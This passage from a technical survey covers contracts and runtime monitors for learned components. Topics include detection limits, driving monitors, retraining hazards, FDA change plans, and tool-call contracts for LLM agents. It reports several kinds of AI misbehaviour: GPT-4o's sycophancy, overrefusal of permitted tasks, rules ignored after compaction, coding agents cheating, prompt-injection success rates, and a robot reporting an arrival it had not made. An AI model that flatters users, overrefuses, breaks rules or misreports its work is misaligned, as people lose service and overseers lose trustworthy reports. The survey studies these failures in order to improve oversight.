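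More elaborate detectors examine the network's internal values, but no detector can work for every kind of unfamiliar input. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call detection *learnable* if, with enough familiar examples, a detector gets as close as desired to the best result possible for its type, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration. They proved that detection is not learnable if all combinations are allowed.

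Checking is difficult when an input could either meet or violate the assumptions. Suppose some images of fog at dusk look exactly like images of a grey morning. A detector must either accept these images and miss some fog, or reject them and raise false alarms on grey mornings. The better choice depends on how common such fog is, which can't be learned from training images without fog.

A second theorem shows that even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never look alike, detection is not learnable for detectors of limited complexity that accept infinitely many inputs. Roughly, the training examples always leave gaps, and unfamiliar inputs could lie in any of them.

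Detection can succeed under narrower conditions, for example if the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations need different detectors. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find the impossibility results too pessimistic, since detectors work reasonably well in practice. They show that detection becomes learnable in several of the impossible cases under a weaker definition of learnability, which roughly lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. Under that definition, a developer may not know beforehand how much data is enough. A monitor's own label should therefore list the kinds of unfamiliar input on which the developer tested it.

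### Misses and false alarms

A network can be right about an unfamiliar image. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how much this matters for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. By their fairly strict standard for locating the runway, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

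They tried three monitors. One checked whether the aircraft's position and orientation were within the operating range, one checked four properties of the image, and one compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections in training. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the errors that a program would catch if it rejected the same number of images at random.

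| Monitor | Errors caught (% of all images) | Correct outputs rejected (% of all images) | Errors caught by random rejection (% of all images) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating range | 4.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| Internal values | 4.0 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

Together, the monitors caught about half the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The network was still wrong on 18% of the images they accepted. Only the monitor on internal values did much better than random rejection. This comparison slightly understates the operating-range monitor's performance, because the contract requires it to reject images from outside the range even when the network is right.

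The detector based on image properties did much better when Dario and colleagues damaged the images. It caught every error in images with strong noise or strong defocus. But with the mildest noise, it rejected almost every image, even though the network was right on 68% of them. With a moderate blur, like that of frosted glass, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the detector caught less than a sixth of these errors. Dario and colleagues consider the current rate of false alarms too high for safety-critical systems.

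*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) also reports that two standard types of classifier, used as monitors, did no better than chance in one comparison.

Yang and Wang report much better figures for a monitor that checks a network's outputs. They tested a pedestrian detector in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and required it to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. In 100 difficult runs with rain, glare, fog or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

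However, Yang and Wang counted failures by the same rule that the monitor checks, so the 29 out of 31 doesn't measure how well the monitor catches dangerous errors in general. In both missed cases, the network had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang suggest a new rule that forbids calling a real pedestrian a statue. A simulator can check this rule, but a car on the road can't, because it would already have to know that the object is a pedestrian.

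### Correcting an estimate instead of rejecting it

If a monitor rejects an estimate, the system has nothing to act on. The system can instead work out what the true state might be and act cautiously. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, tried this on a real quadcopter that used a camera to find a small pad and land on it. Ordinary vision software estimated the pad's position from a printed marker. The main source of error was a time lag between the camera and the laboratory system that tracked the quadcopter.

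Sun and colleagues trained a small neural network on 5,000 measurements to surround each estimate of the pad's position with an ellipsoid that should contain the true position. If the ellipsoid fitted into a 10 × 10 × 5 centimetre box, the quadcopter landed. Otherwise it moved closer and measured again. It landed safely in all 10 trials, whereas a version that relied on its first estimate failed in 9 of 10.

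The ellipsoids were reliable only with the camera settings used in training. Sun and colleagues report that the pad was outside the ellipsoid in 0.19% of measurements with those settings, although a single miss in about 300 measurements would be 0.33%. The rate rose to 11.05% when they increased the number of images waiting in the camera's memory from one to five, which made the images older. The operating range therefore included a software setting that few people would think to put on a label.

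Miao and colleagues later applied the idea in their cruise-control tests with three steering controllers. The correction worked in all 15 unsafe scenarios with one controller, 12 with another and only 6 with the third, although the vision networks and the correction were the same. Success evidently depends on the choice of controller as well as the accuracy of the correction.

Miao and colleagues' safety proof also relies on the assumption that any action that keeps the car safe in a riskier state also keeps it safe in a less risky one. This is reasonable for the distance to the car ahead, because braking that prevents a collision at a gap of 14 metres also prevents one at 26. It fails for their other example, the distance from the middle of the lane, because steering right keeps a car near the left edge in its lane but could push one near the right edge out.

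### Tracing crashes to broken contracts

Goyal and colleagues used monitors to find out which component was responsible for a crash. They wrote contracts for the perception and control components of InterFuser, a publicly available driving program, and for the surrounding traffic. One contract allows an error of at most 2 metres in the distance to another car. They used a program to prove that these contracts together rule out crashes into a car ahead. They then ran 288 drives on a simulated motorway in CARLA, with two other cars in various positions, and checked every contract.

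InterFuser crashed in 62 drives. In three of them, no component had broken its contract, and the cause was a mistake in how the monitors counted crashes after another car had hit InterFuser's. In the other 59, at least one component broke its contract in the final dangerous moments: perception in 58 cases, control in 52, and both in 51.

They then split control into a planner, which calculates how far the car can safely drive, and a part that decides whether to brake. Before 45 of the crashes, the second part failed to brake even though the distance calculated by the planner indicated danger. A real car could run a check for this, because it needs only the car's speed and the planner's output. The perception monitor, by contrast, compares each estimate with the true position from the simulator, so it can be used in testing but not on the road.

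The results also show that a switching point that comes too late can leave the car without room to stop. Goyal and colleagues define danger as a gap of no more than the braking distance plus 1 metre, and a car at 90 km/h covers that extra metre in 0.04 seconds. In 61 of the 62 crashes, the car never had room to stop once the gap met this definition. Some of these crashes may still have been avoidable, because the formula treats the car ahead as stationary. But InterFuser detects nothing beyond 20 metres, and a car braking at 4.6 m/s² can stop within that distance only from 49 km/h or less, even if its brakes respond instantly.

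### The price of a needless switch

The perception component violated its contract in 169 of the 288 drives. Since only 62 drives ended in a crash, a switch that reacted to every violation would have interrupted at least 107 drives that ended without a crash. The situations were deliberately difficult, and in ordinary traffic a larger share of the interventions would probably be needless.

Suppose one drive in 10,000 includes a dangerous perception failure. A monitor that catches 94% of failures but raises a false alarm in 3.6% of ordinary drives, the highest rate consistent with Yang and Wang's data, would intervene needlessly about 385 times for each failure it catches. It would be worthwhile only if a needless intervention did less than 1/385 of the harm of an uncaught failure. Sudden braking on a clear motorway might not meet that standard, because the car behind may not stop in time.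 A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would be much easier to justify, with about 11 needless interventions for each useful one. But by the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is this low would require about 3,000 ordinary drives without a false alarm, and Yang and Wang ran 100 in a simulator.

False alarms do less harm when the response is milder. Yang and Wang suggest that in less critical situations, a car could slow down, leave a larger gap and ask the driver to take over. Miao and colleagues used an even milder correction, which hardly slowed the car.

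The monitor could also wait for two more images to confirm a problem before it acts, so that many isolated errors no longer trigger it. But at ten images a second, the car travels another 5 metres during that wait if it is going 90 km/h. The switching point then has to move at least 5 metres further from the obstacle, which causes other needless switches. Sun and colleagues' quadcopter could measure again with little downside because it can hover.

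## Keeping the contract true when a component changes

Monitors track changes in a component's inputs, outputs or surroundings, but developers also change the component itself. They retrain a network to add new data, correct known mistakes or make it run on cheaper hardware, and the old label no longer applies to the retrained network. Retraining can make a system less safe even if the network scores better, because neighbouring components may depend on behaviour missing from the label.

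Suppose a car has a pedestrian detector and tracking software. The software remembers a pedestrian through three missed images in a row, but loses them after a fourth. A developer tests two versions of the detector in 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian, with ten images each:

| | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images missed, out of 10,000 | 400 | 300 |
| Missed in runs of one to three | 360 | 100 |
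| Missed in runs of four | 40 | 200 |
| Pedestrians lost by the software | 10 | 50 |

The new version misses pedestrians in a quarter fewer images, but the software loses five times as many pedestrians. This could happen if most of the old version's mistakes came from image noise, which varies from one image to the next. Retraining might remove those mistakes but make the network worse at recognising people with umbrellas, so that it misses them in several images in a row.

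If the old label guaranteed at most 4% missed images and the new one guarantees at most 3%, the new contract refines the old one. Refinement makes a replacement safe only if the system's safety argument depends on the contract alone. Here the argument also depended on the misses being scattered, an assumption nobody had written down. The old label allowed 100 lost pedestrians, since all 400 misses could have come in runs of four.

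### Improvements that make a system worse

Sculley, Holt and colleagues warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that dependencies of this kind make learned systems expensive to maintain. One problem they list is "undeclared consumers", programs that use a model's output without its developer knowing. The developer can't ask what these programs depend on, which is a good reason to keep a list of users, as the FAA expects for reusable aviation software.

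Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, gave an early experimental demonstration that improving one model can worsen a second model that uses its output, even after developers retrain the second model. They call such an update a *self-defeating improvement*.

Wu and colleagues' test system uses pairs of street images from two cameras side by side. A network estimates each point's disparity, which is how far the point shifts between the two images. Ordinary software calculates depth as a constant divided by the disparity, and separate networks use the resulting 3D points to detect cars and pedestrians. Wu and colleagues trained one disparity network to minimise depth error and another to minimise disparity error. They judged both networks by disparity error, so the second counted as an improvement, with an average error of 1.21 instead of 1.28.

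The table shows how two types of detector scored on three-dimensional average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Detector | With the original network | With the improved network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |

Distance probably explains the result for cars. The improved network's disparity error was lower within 20 metres (1.21 instead of 1.32) but higher beyond 40 metres (1.20 instead of 1.12), and most cars were fairly far away. The same disparity error also causes a larger error in distance at long range. If C is 400, a point 10 metres away has a disparity of 40, and a point 50 metres away has a disparity of 8. Underestimating both disparities by 1 moves the near point by about 0.3 metres and the far point by about 7 metres.

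This doesn't explain the pedestrian scores, which counted only people within 20 metres. Wu and colleagues suggest that noisier data on distant pedestrians made it harder for the detector to learn what pedestrians look like at any distance. When they trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the improved network gave better results with both. But Point-RCNN's score only rose from 30.53 to 34.20, slightly below the 34.42 it had before any changes.

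The drops for cars are only about a point each, and the published scores have no margins of error, so chance may explain some of them. Chance is less likely to explain the drop of almost 7 points for pedestrians.

Correcting one model can also do harm if its errors used to cancel out another's. If a camera overestimates a distance by 1 metre and a radar underestimates it by 1 metre, their average is right. Correcting only the camera makes the average half a metre too short. Retraining the other model could fix this simple case, but Wu and colleagues construct cases in which retraining can't help, because the corrected model's output no longer contains information that the other model needs.

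Changes that are safe individually can also be harmful in combination. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) studies a detector of fake medical images that repeatedly revises itself. In one run, it adopted seven such changes at once. Afterwards it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, whereas it had previously been better at recognising fakes. Ten more rounds of revision did not fix the problem. Developers therefore need to test the whole update as well as each change.

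### What to do after an update

The developer and the integrator can divide the work into four steps:

1. Write the new version's contract and check whether it refines the old one. If it doesn't, someone has to recheck every safety argument that used the old contract.
2. Decide which evidence still applies. Calculations about the brakes or the controller don't depend on the network's weights, so they carry over. Test scores, conformal margins and proofs about the old network don't carry over without a further argument.
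3. Test the new network together with its neighbours, in the conditions that matter to them. In the pedestrian example, this means counting lost pedestrians as well as missed images. Compare the versions case by case, because two networks with the same score can fail on different people.
4. Issue a new label, tell everyone who uses the component, and keep the old version in case they need to go back to it.

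After a small change, a developer can sometimes extend old test results to the new network. In the distance example, the old network's error exceeds 1 metre on at most 0.1% of images. Suppose the developer runs both versions on 30,000 independent images from the operating range, and their estimates never differ by more than 0.2 metres. By the 3/n rule, the estimates differ by more than 0.2 metres on at most 0.01% of images. The new network's error therefore exceeds 1.2 metres on at most 0.11% of images. The two original bounds each have 95% confidence, so the combined bound has at least 90%.

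This comparison takes little work because it doesn't require measuring the true distances. But the new guarantee is weaker than the old one, so it is useful only if the rest of the system can tolerate an error of 1.2 metres. The method also works better for compression than for retraining meant to correct large mistakes, since a network that corrects them will differ from the old one by more than 0.2 metres.

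### Reusing a proof

The same comparison works for proofs. The small network in the section on verifiers computes y = max(0, 2x) − max(0, 2x − 1) for x between 0 and 1. Its output never exceeds 1, and its contract allows outputs up to 1.25. Suppose retraining changes the first 2 to 2.1. The output then rises by at most 0.1, so it can't exceed 1.1, and the contract still holds without another search. If the weight becomes 2.3 instead, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 1.3, and the network does break the contract because its output reaches 1.3 when x is 1.

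When the old proof has too little slack for this, a verifier can still reuse its division of the inputs. The original proof with interval bounds divided the range into five pieces. With the weight of 2.1, the bounds still prove the contract for the piece covering the lower half of the range but fail on the other four. Splitting each of those once more completes the proof in 13 calculations, compared with 17 for a verifier that starts again from the full range. In 2023, Shubham Ugare and colleagues built a verifier that reuses earlier splits, and reported that it checked altered versions of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks 3.8 times as fast on average.

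Dividing a proof into parts can save even more work. If a developer splits a network as Duong and colleagues do and retrains only the later layers, the proof about the earlier layers still holds. The proof about the rest of the system also remains valid if the property required of the network stays the same. After retraining the vancomycin network, for example, engineers would have to rerun the network verifier but could keep the induction over the doses.

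### Components that keep learning

Some components change many times a second, which leaves no time to write a new label for each change. *Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms* (Bychkov, 2026) proposes contracts that must hold throughout learning. In the model, each drone adjusts its controller every 10 to 100 milliseconds, a program that coordinates the drones learns every 1 to 10 seconds, and a slower process adjusts the learning itself. The coordinating program's inputs depend on the controllers' weights, so those inputs drift even when the drones' environment stays the same.

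One contract limits how far the weights can move in a single update. Suppose the limit is 0.001 and the coordinating program's inputs change at most twice as much as the weights. If the controllers update every 100 milliseconds and the program every 10 seconds, the controllers update 100 times for each program update. The program's inputs can drift by at most 100 × 0.001 × 2 = 0.2 in that time. If coordination still works with a drift of 0.3, a margin of 0.1 remains for other changes.

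Limiting each update to 0.001 is not enough for a long flight, because an hour's 36,000 updates could move a weight by 36 if they all went in the same direction. Bychkov therefore assumes a learning rule that also pulls weights back towards zero. If each update shrinks a weight by 1% and then adds at most 0.001, a weight that starts at zero can never exceed 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1.

Another contract requires each drone's safety response in dangerous situations to stay exactly as it was before learning. The easiest way to meet it is probably to exclude that part of the controller from learning. Bychkov supports the theory with calculations for swarms of 10, 30 and 100 drones, in which breaking a single condition could let errors grow without limit.

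### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the manufacturer describe future changes in an earlier application. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan should have three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them with criteria fixed in advance, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The current version, from August 2025, keeps these parts.

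In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer may retrain it to reduce false alarms, provided that it still detects almost as many real emergencies. If the new version can predict instability in advance, the manufacturer needs a new application before advertising that ability. In another example, a manufacturer makes a planned change to ventilator software but has to test it against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, which may also require a new application.

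The monitor's manufacturer has to compare each new version with the original device to prevent a gradual decline. Suppose the permitted loss is 5 percentage points and every update loses 2. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, five updates could all pass and lose 10 points in total. The third update fails when compared with the original, because the total loss has reached 6 points.

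#### A real update

Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 uses only CT scans. Version 2, which the maker developed under such a plan, also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of whom are employees of the maker, compared the two versions on the same 300 patients in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026).

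| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with the disease identified, out of 83 | 34 | 37 |
| Patients without it correctly ruled out, out of 217 | 188 | 191 |

The plan allowed a loss of up to 10 percentage points. The 95% intervals excluded a loss of more than 1.2 points in the share of patients with the disease who were correctly identified, and of more than 0.5 points in the share of patients without it who were correctly ruled out. The versions disagreed on ten patients. The published figures imply that version 2 was right for eight of them and version 1 for two, so the update introduced two new errors even though it stayed within the plan's limit.

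A version that always needed the breathing measurement would not refine version 1, because it would rely on an extra assumption. The maker avoided this by keeping version 1 as a fallback, which handled the 29 patients without a measurement. The update still adds an assumption for everyone else, since a mistyped measurement can now affect the diagnosis. If the maker uses these 300 patients to choose between future versions, it will need new patients to test the one it chooses.

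Other manufacturers have such plans. GE HealthCare (2026) announced in June that the FDA had cleared its software for outlining organs before radiation therapy, along with a plan for future models. European legislators are considering similar plans for medical devices, but *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that manufacturers often can't foresee what changes they will want to make. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* emphasises that an authorised plan doesn't give a device general permission to keep learning by itself.

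### Models on someone else's servers

These plans assume that the manufacturer decides when the model changes. Many products now use a model that runs on another company's servers. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* (2026) warns that the supplier may update the model after the medical device is on the market.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, without changing its name. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company explained in May that its usual tests and a trial with some users had looked good, although a few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. It had no pre-release test specifically for excessive agreement. OpenAI also thought the problem might have come from combining several changes that had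 each looked beneficial, much as in *MedForge-RSI*.

Developers who build products on hosted models can often choose a dated version that the supplier promises not to retrain, but the software around the model can still change. In August 2025, a fault at Anthropic sent some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts, which made some answers worse. Anthropic reported that this affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Its own tests did not detect the decline that users were noticing.

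A customer could look for such faults by sending a fixed set of test questions every day. To have a 95% chance of encountering a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, the customer would need about 375 independent questions, and would also have to recognise a slightly worse answer. One customer's questions might not have been independent in this case, because Anthropic's system tended to send follow-up requests to the same server.

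Suppliers also withdraw models. In April 2025, OpenAI told developers that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API in July, less than five months after releasing it. Anyone who had based a safety argument on tests of that model had three months to repeat those tests on another.

FDA raised the problem of hosted models in a discussion paper in August 2026. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product. The discussion paper sets no requirements, and FDA took comments until 19 October. Monitoring alone would reveal many changes only after they had reached patients, so a manufacturer would also need the supplier to announce changes in advance and keep the old version running while the manufacturer tests the new one.

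## Writing contracts for language models and agents

A *language model* is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Many products now use one as an *agent*. Ordinary software gives the model a task and carries out the actions it requests, such as sending an email or paying a refund. The software then returns the results so that the model can choose its next action. Each request for an action is a *tool call*.

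A contract for a language model agent is hard to write. The vancomycin network had five numerical inputs with fixed ranges, but a language model accepts almost any text, so a verifier can't search all its inputs. It usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can lead to a refund in one run and a refusal in the next. Its instructions are in ordinary language, which can be vague. For example, "refund small amounts without approval" sets no exact limit. Because the agent can call tools, a mistake can cost money before anyone has read the output.

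The guarantee must also allow for more than one correct answer, so *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) defines a class of acceptable outcomes, which can include declining a request or passing it to a person. For example, if a customer asks for a refund a day too late, the class might contain a polite refusal, store credit and a transfer to a supervisor. Limits such as a spending cap can go into a separate document with its own version number, so that a company can lower the cap without rewriting every contract.

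### Contracts over tool calls

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write contracts about tool calls, which mostly avoids the problem of describing text. Their program, ContrAgent, sits between an agent and its tools and turns each call into a list of simple facts, such as whether the call is a refund, whether the amount is within a limit and how many refunds came before. A contract combines these facts with terms such as "always", "until" and "eventually". The checking uses no language model, so the same sequence of calls always gets the same verdict.

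In ContrAgent's main example, the agent must obtain approval, must not pay a refund before then, and must never refund more than $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a $50 refund, ContrAgent blocks the call before any money moves and reports the broken rule to the agent so that it can try something else.

The contract can also have an assumption, for instance that a policy service supplies valid information about what the agent may refund. At each point in a run, the contract has one of three verdicts:

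| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACTIVE | Neither the assumption nor the guarantee has permanently failed | The agent is waiting for approval |
| FAIL | The guarantee has permanently failed, and the assumption has not | The agent proposes a $50 refund |
| IDLE | The assumption has permanently failed, which releases the agent from the guarantee | The policy service sends invalid information |

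The verdict can be ACTIVE while the agent still has required actions to complete. If the contract requires a confirmation email after each refund, the verdict stays ACTIVE while the email is outstanding and becomes FAIL if the session ends without it.

During a live run, ContrAgent also intervenes when an assumption fails. It can withhold the invalid information from the agent, but it can't undo what the tool has already done.

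When it grades a finished run, however, its rule can excuse a failure because of something that happens later. Suppose the agent pays $50 and the policy service first sends invalid information ten minutes later. The assumption is then false for the run as a whole, so the verdict is IDLE and the agent is not blamed. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) uses a better rule for its robots. It counts a failure against a component if the component's assumption had held up to that moment, whatever happens afterwards.

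### How well the checks worked

Xiao and colleagues ran their only live test on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a written procedure permits some requests and forbids others. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks in each of seven settings, such as a bank and a library.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Typical extra time per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
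| No procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the model's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

Putting the procedure in the instructions made the model refuse many requests it should have granted. With a weaker model, this method blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

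The benchmark suits ContrAgent because the benchmark's procedures are already precise enough to turn into contracts. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs in which various models had broken a procedure, the contracts caught only 75% of the runs overall and 55% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. At the 55% rate, ContrAgent should have raised the share of forbidden tasks blocked from 32% to about 69%, but it raised it to 98%. The live tasks may have depended more on rules that the contracts cover.

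A second test concerned *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. In recorded runs of 22 models, contracts reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% and wrongly blocked 0.8% of harmless runs. But Xiao and colleagues took the list of legitimate recipients partly from the benchmark's own solutions, which a company would not have. In 82% of the attacks that the contracts missed, the agent made no harmful tool call. Some of these attacks only changed what it wrote to the user.

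In a third test, on 571 records of agent behaviour, contracts identified 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of their alarms were correct.

In the last test, the results depended heavily on which rules the contract contained. On recorded customer-service conversations from another benchmark, Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the type of service. When Xiao and colleagues also required it to follow every rule in the company's policy, the figure fell to 0% for every type. The main reason was a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which Claude broke in at least 97% of its successful conversations. Without that rule, the figures were 59%, 26% and 19%. A strict checker treats breaking this rule as equivalent to paying the wrong person, so someone has to decide which violations matter.

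### What a contract over actions can state

These contracts are good at catching sequences of calls that are harmful together but harmless individually. They can require that an agent check the policy before issuing a refund, make no more than two transfers, or leave a customer's file unchanged after a money-laundering check. A monitor that checks each call separately would miss violations of all three.

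Contracts for language models and agents can't express the condition that advice is true. Suppose an agent answers questions about taking two drugs together. A contract can require it to look up both drugs in a database before answering, and can check that the answer contains the word "warning". The agent could still misread the database and recommend a dangerous combination.

Even a rule about the order of actions can be too weak. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Alglave and Cousot (2026) describe an agent that helps a user, Oma, renew her passport. The agent checks her draft, the draft passes, and Oma then edits a required field. The rule "submit only after a successful check" now permits the agent to submit the edited draft without checking it again. A better rule requires a new check after every edit, but this works only if the monitor enforcing the rule can detect the edits. Alglave and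 Cousot prove that a monitor can allow exactly the right actions only if situations it cannot distinguish never require different decisions.

### Rules that disappear during long runs

A contract enforced by a separate program stays in force however long the agent runs. Many companies instead write their rules into the text that the model receives, and these rules can get lost because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task approaches that limit, the software uses a model to summarise the work so far, deletes the original text and continues from the summary. Developers call this *compaction*.

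Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later asked them to break it. No model broke the rule while it was in view. After one compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary, they broke it in 30% of cases. The summary was clearly the cause. The models never broke the rule when the summary kept it, as judged by another language model, but broke it 38% of the time when the summary left it out. Compaction increased violations most for rules specific to a company, while models still usually refused requests to leak passwords or destroy data, as they had been trained to do. Chen deliberately used very short summaries, so the rate in ordinary products may be lower. Adding the rule back after every compaction prevented all violations in the main tests and took only about 47 tokens (words or pieces of words).

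Normal summaries omit rules too. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave coding agents three rules against cheating, including a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7 rules on average, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5.

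In 44 real coding sessions, compaction summaries lost 6% of users' instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can work out what it is building by rereading its files, but those files rarely contain instructions about what it must not do. For two of the models, more frequent compaction hardly affected test scores, so a developer looking only at scores would miss the problem. Salle and colleagues didn't show that losing instructions causes cheating. In their runs, cheating began before the first compaction.

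Some models also begin to break rules that are still in their context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports that Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but included a required incident number every time. Two of the other three models with detailed results showed the same pattern, and the third followed nearly all its rules. A monitor that checks only whether required items are present would miss these violations. The rules tested were about formatting, and models might follow a ban on revealing passwords more reliably. Chen's models never broke a rule that was still in their context, but they worked with less text.

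In a contract, "the rules are in the model's current text" is therefore an assumption that the surrounding software must make true after every compaction.

### Agents that check each other

Companies often use a second agent to check or continue the work of the first. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested how often two agents break their contracts on the same task. In 6,000 tasks, one agent handed its work to a second copy of the same small model. The first agent failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%.

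| | If failures were independent | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both agents fail | 14.6% | 36.3% |
| At least one succeeds | 85.4% | 63.7% |
| Both succeed | 38.1% | 59.7% |

Because the two agents mostly fail on the same tasks, multiplying their failure rates makes a backup look much more reliable than it is. Assuming independence also makes a chain in which both agents must succeed look less reliable than it is.

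When the first agent failed, the second also failed 92% of the time. Using another company's model for the second agent reduced this only to 87%. This may be partly because the second agent received the first one's faulty work, but agents that worked separately also tended to fail together.

The sum rule for failures does not assume that failures are independent, but here it guarantees only that both agents succeed on at least 23% of tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues get a better bound by measuring how often agents succeed together. In one group, all four agents succeeded together on 53% of tasks. The success rates of single agents and pairs guaranteed at least 25%, and adding the rates for groups of three raised this to 41%.

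### Asking an agent to design a missing part

An agent can also design a component for a system, which requires knowing what the neighbouring components assume. Damera and colleagues compute this as a quotient, the least demanding contract for the missing component. They asked a language model to design the controller of a simulated warehouse robot. The robot must reach a dock within 90 seconds, drive no faster than 0.5 metres per second and stay at least 0.40 metres from a worker who crosses its path.

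The other components were fixed and had their own assumptions. For example, the vision system locates people accurately only while the robot turns at no more than 0.8 radians (46 degrees) per second. Its reports can also be 0.40 seconds old and overstate the distance to the worker by 0.30 metres.

Damera and colleagues turned the quotient into a condition on signals that the controller receives. At full speed, the reported distance to the worker must be at least the sum of:

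- 0.40 m, the distance the robot has to keep
- 0.30 m for the vision system's error
- 0.04 m for small errors in how the robot and the worker move
- 0.68 m for the worker, who may approach at 1.5 m/s during the 0.40-second delay and the 0.05 seconds until the next command
- 0.22 m for the robot's own movement in that time

This comes to 1.64 metres. If the requirement describes only the robot's mission and assumes its neighbours are perfect, the required reported distance is 0.40 metres.

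They compared the two requirements on 384 possible designs, using 482 simulated scenarios. Twelve designs met the derived requirement, and all were safe even when the neighbours performed as badly as their contracts allow. Of the 112 designs that met the mission-only requirement, 88 were unsafe under the same conditions. The derived requirement was stricter than necessary, since it excluded at least 12 safe designs.

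The model never wrote a controller that passed the tests, so it chose one from the 384 designs. In 30 ordinary runs of the complete robot, every design it chose kept the worker safe, including an unsafe one picked under the mission-only requirement. Damera and colleagues then searched for a difficult setting that was still within all the contracts. In that setting, the unsafe design came too close to the worker in 6 of 22 runs, once to within 0.14 metres. The design chosen under the derived requirement passed all four of its runs. Those four passes are weak evidence, because a design that fails 27% of the time would pass four in a row 28% of the time. The distance it kept is stronger evidence, since it never came within 1.4 metres of the worker.

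Another controller passed the mission-only tests although it spun the robot too fast for its position tracking. In all nine live runs, the robot stopped 0.26 metres from the dock and reported that it had arrived.

The model also chose a safe design when it received the neighbours' limits in ordinary language. The study therefore supports telling an agent what its neighbours assume, but doesn't show that formulas work better than a complete description in prose. Computing the requirement helps because nobody has to remember every assumption, and the program can update the requirement when a neighbour changes.

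### System cards as labels

The closest thing a large language model has to a label is its *system card*, a report that the developer publishes with a new model. It resembles a longer model card and focuses on safety tests. In the European Union, the AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models. Annex XII lists the minimum contents.

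| Field of a label | Typical system card | Annex XII |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interface | Usually left to separate technical documentation | Format and maximum size of inputs and outputs |
| Operating range | Intended and prohibited uses, in general terms | Intended tasks and acceptable-use policy |
| Guarantee | None, only test scores | None |
| Behaviour outside the range | How often the model refuses harmful requests | Not listed |
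| Evidence | Many tests of abilities and safety | Information about training and test data |
| Confidence | Margins of error for some scores | Not listed |
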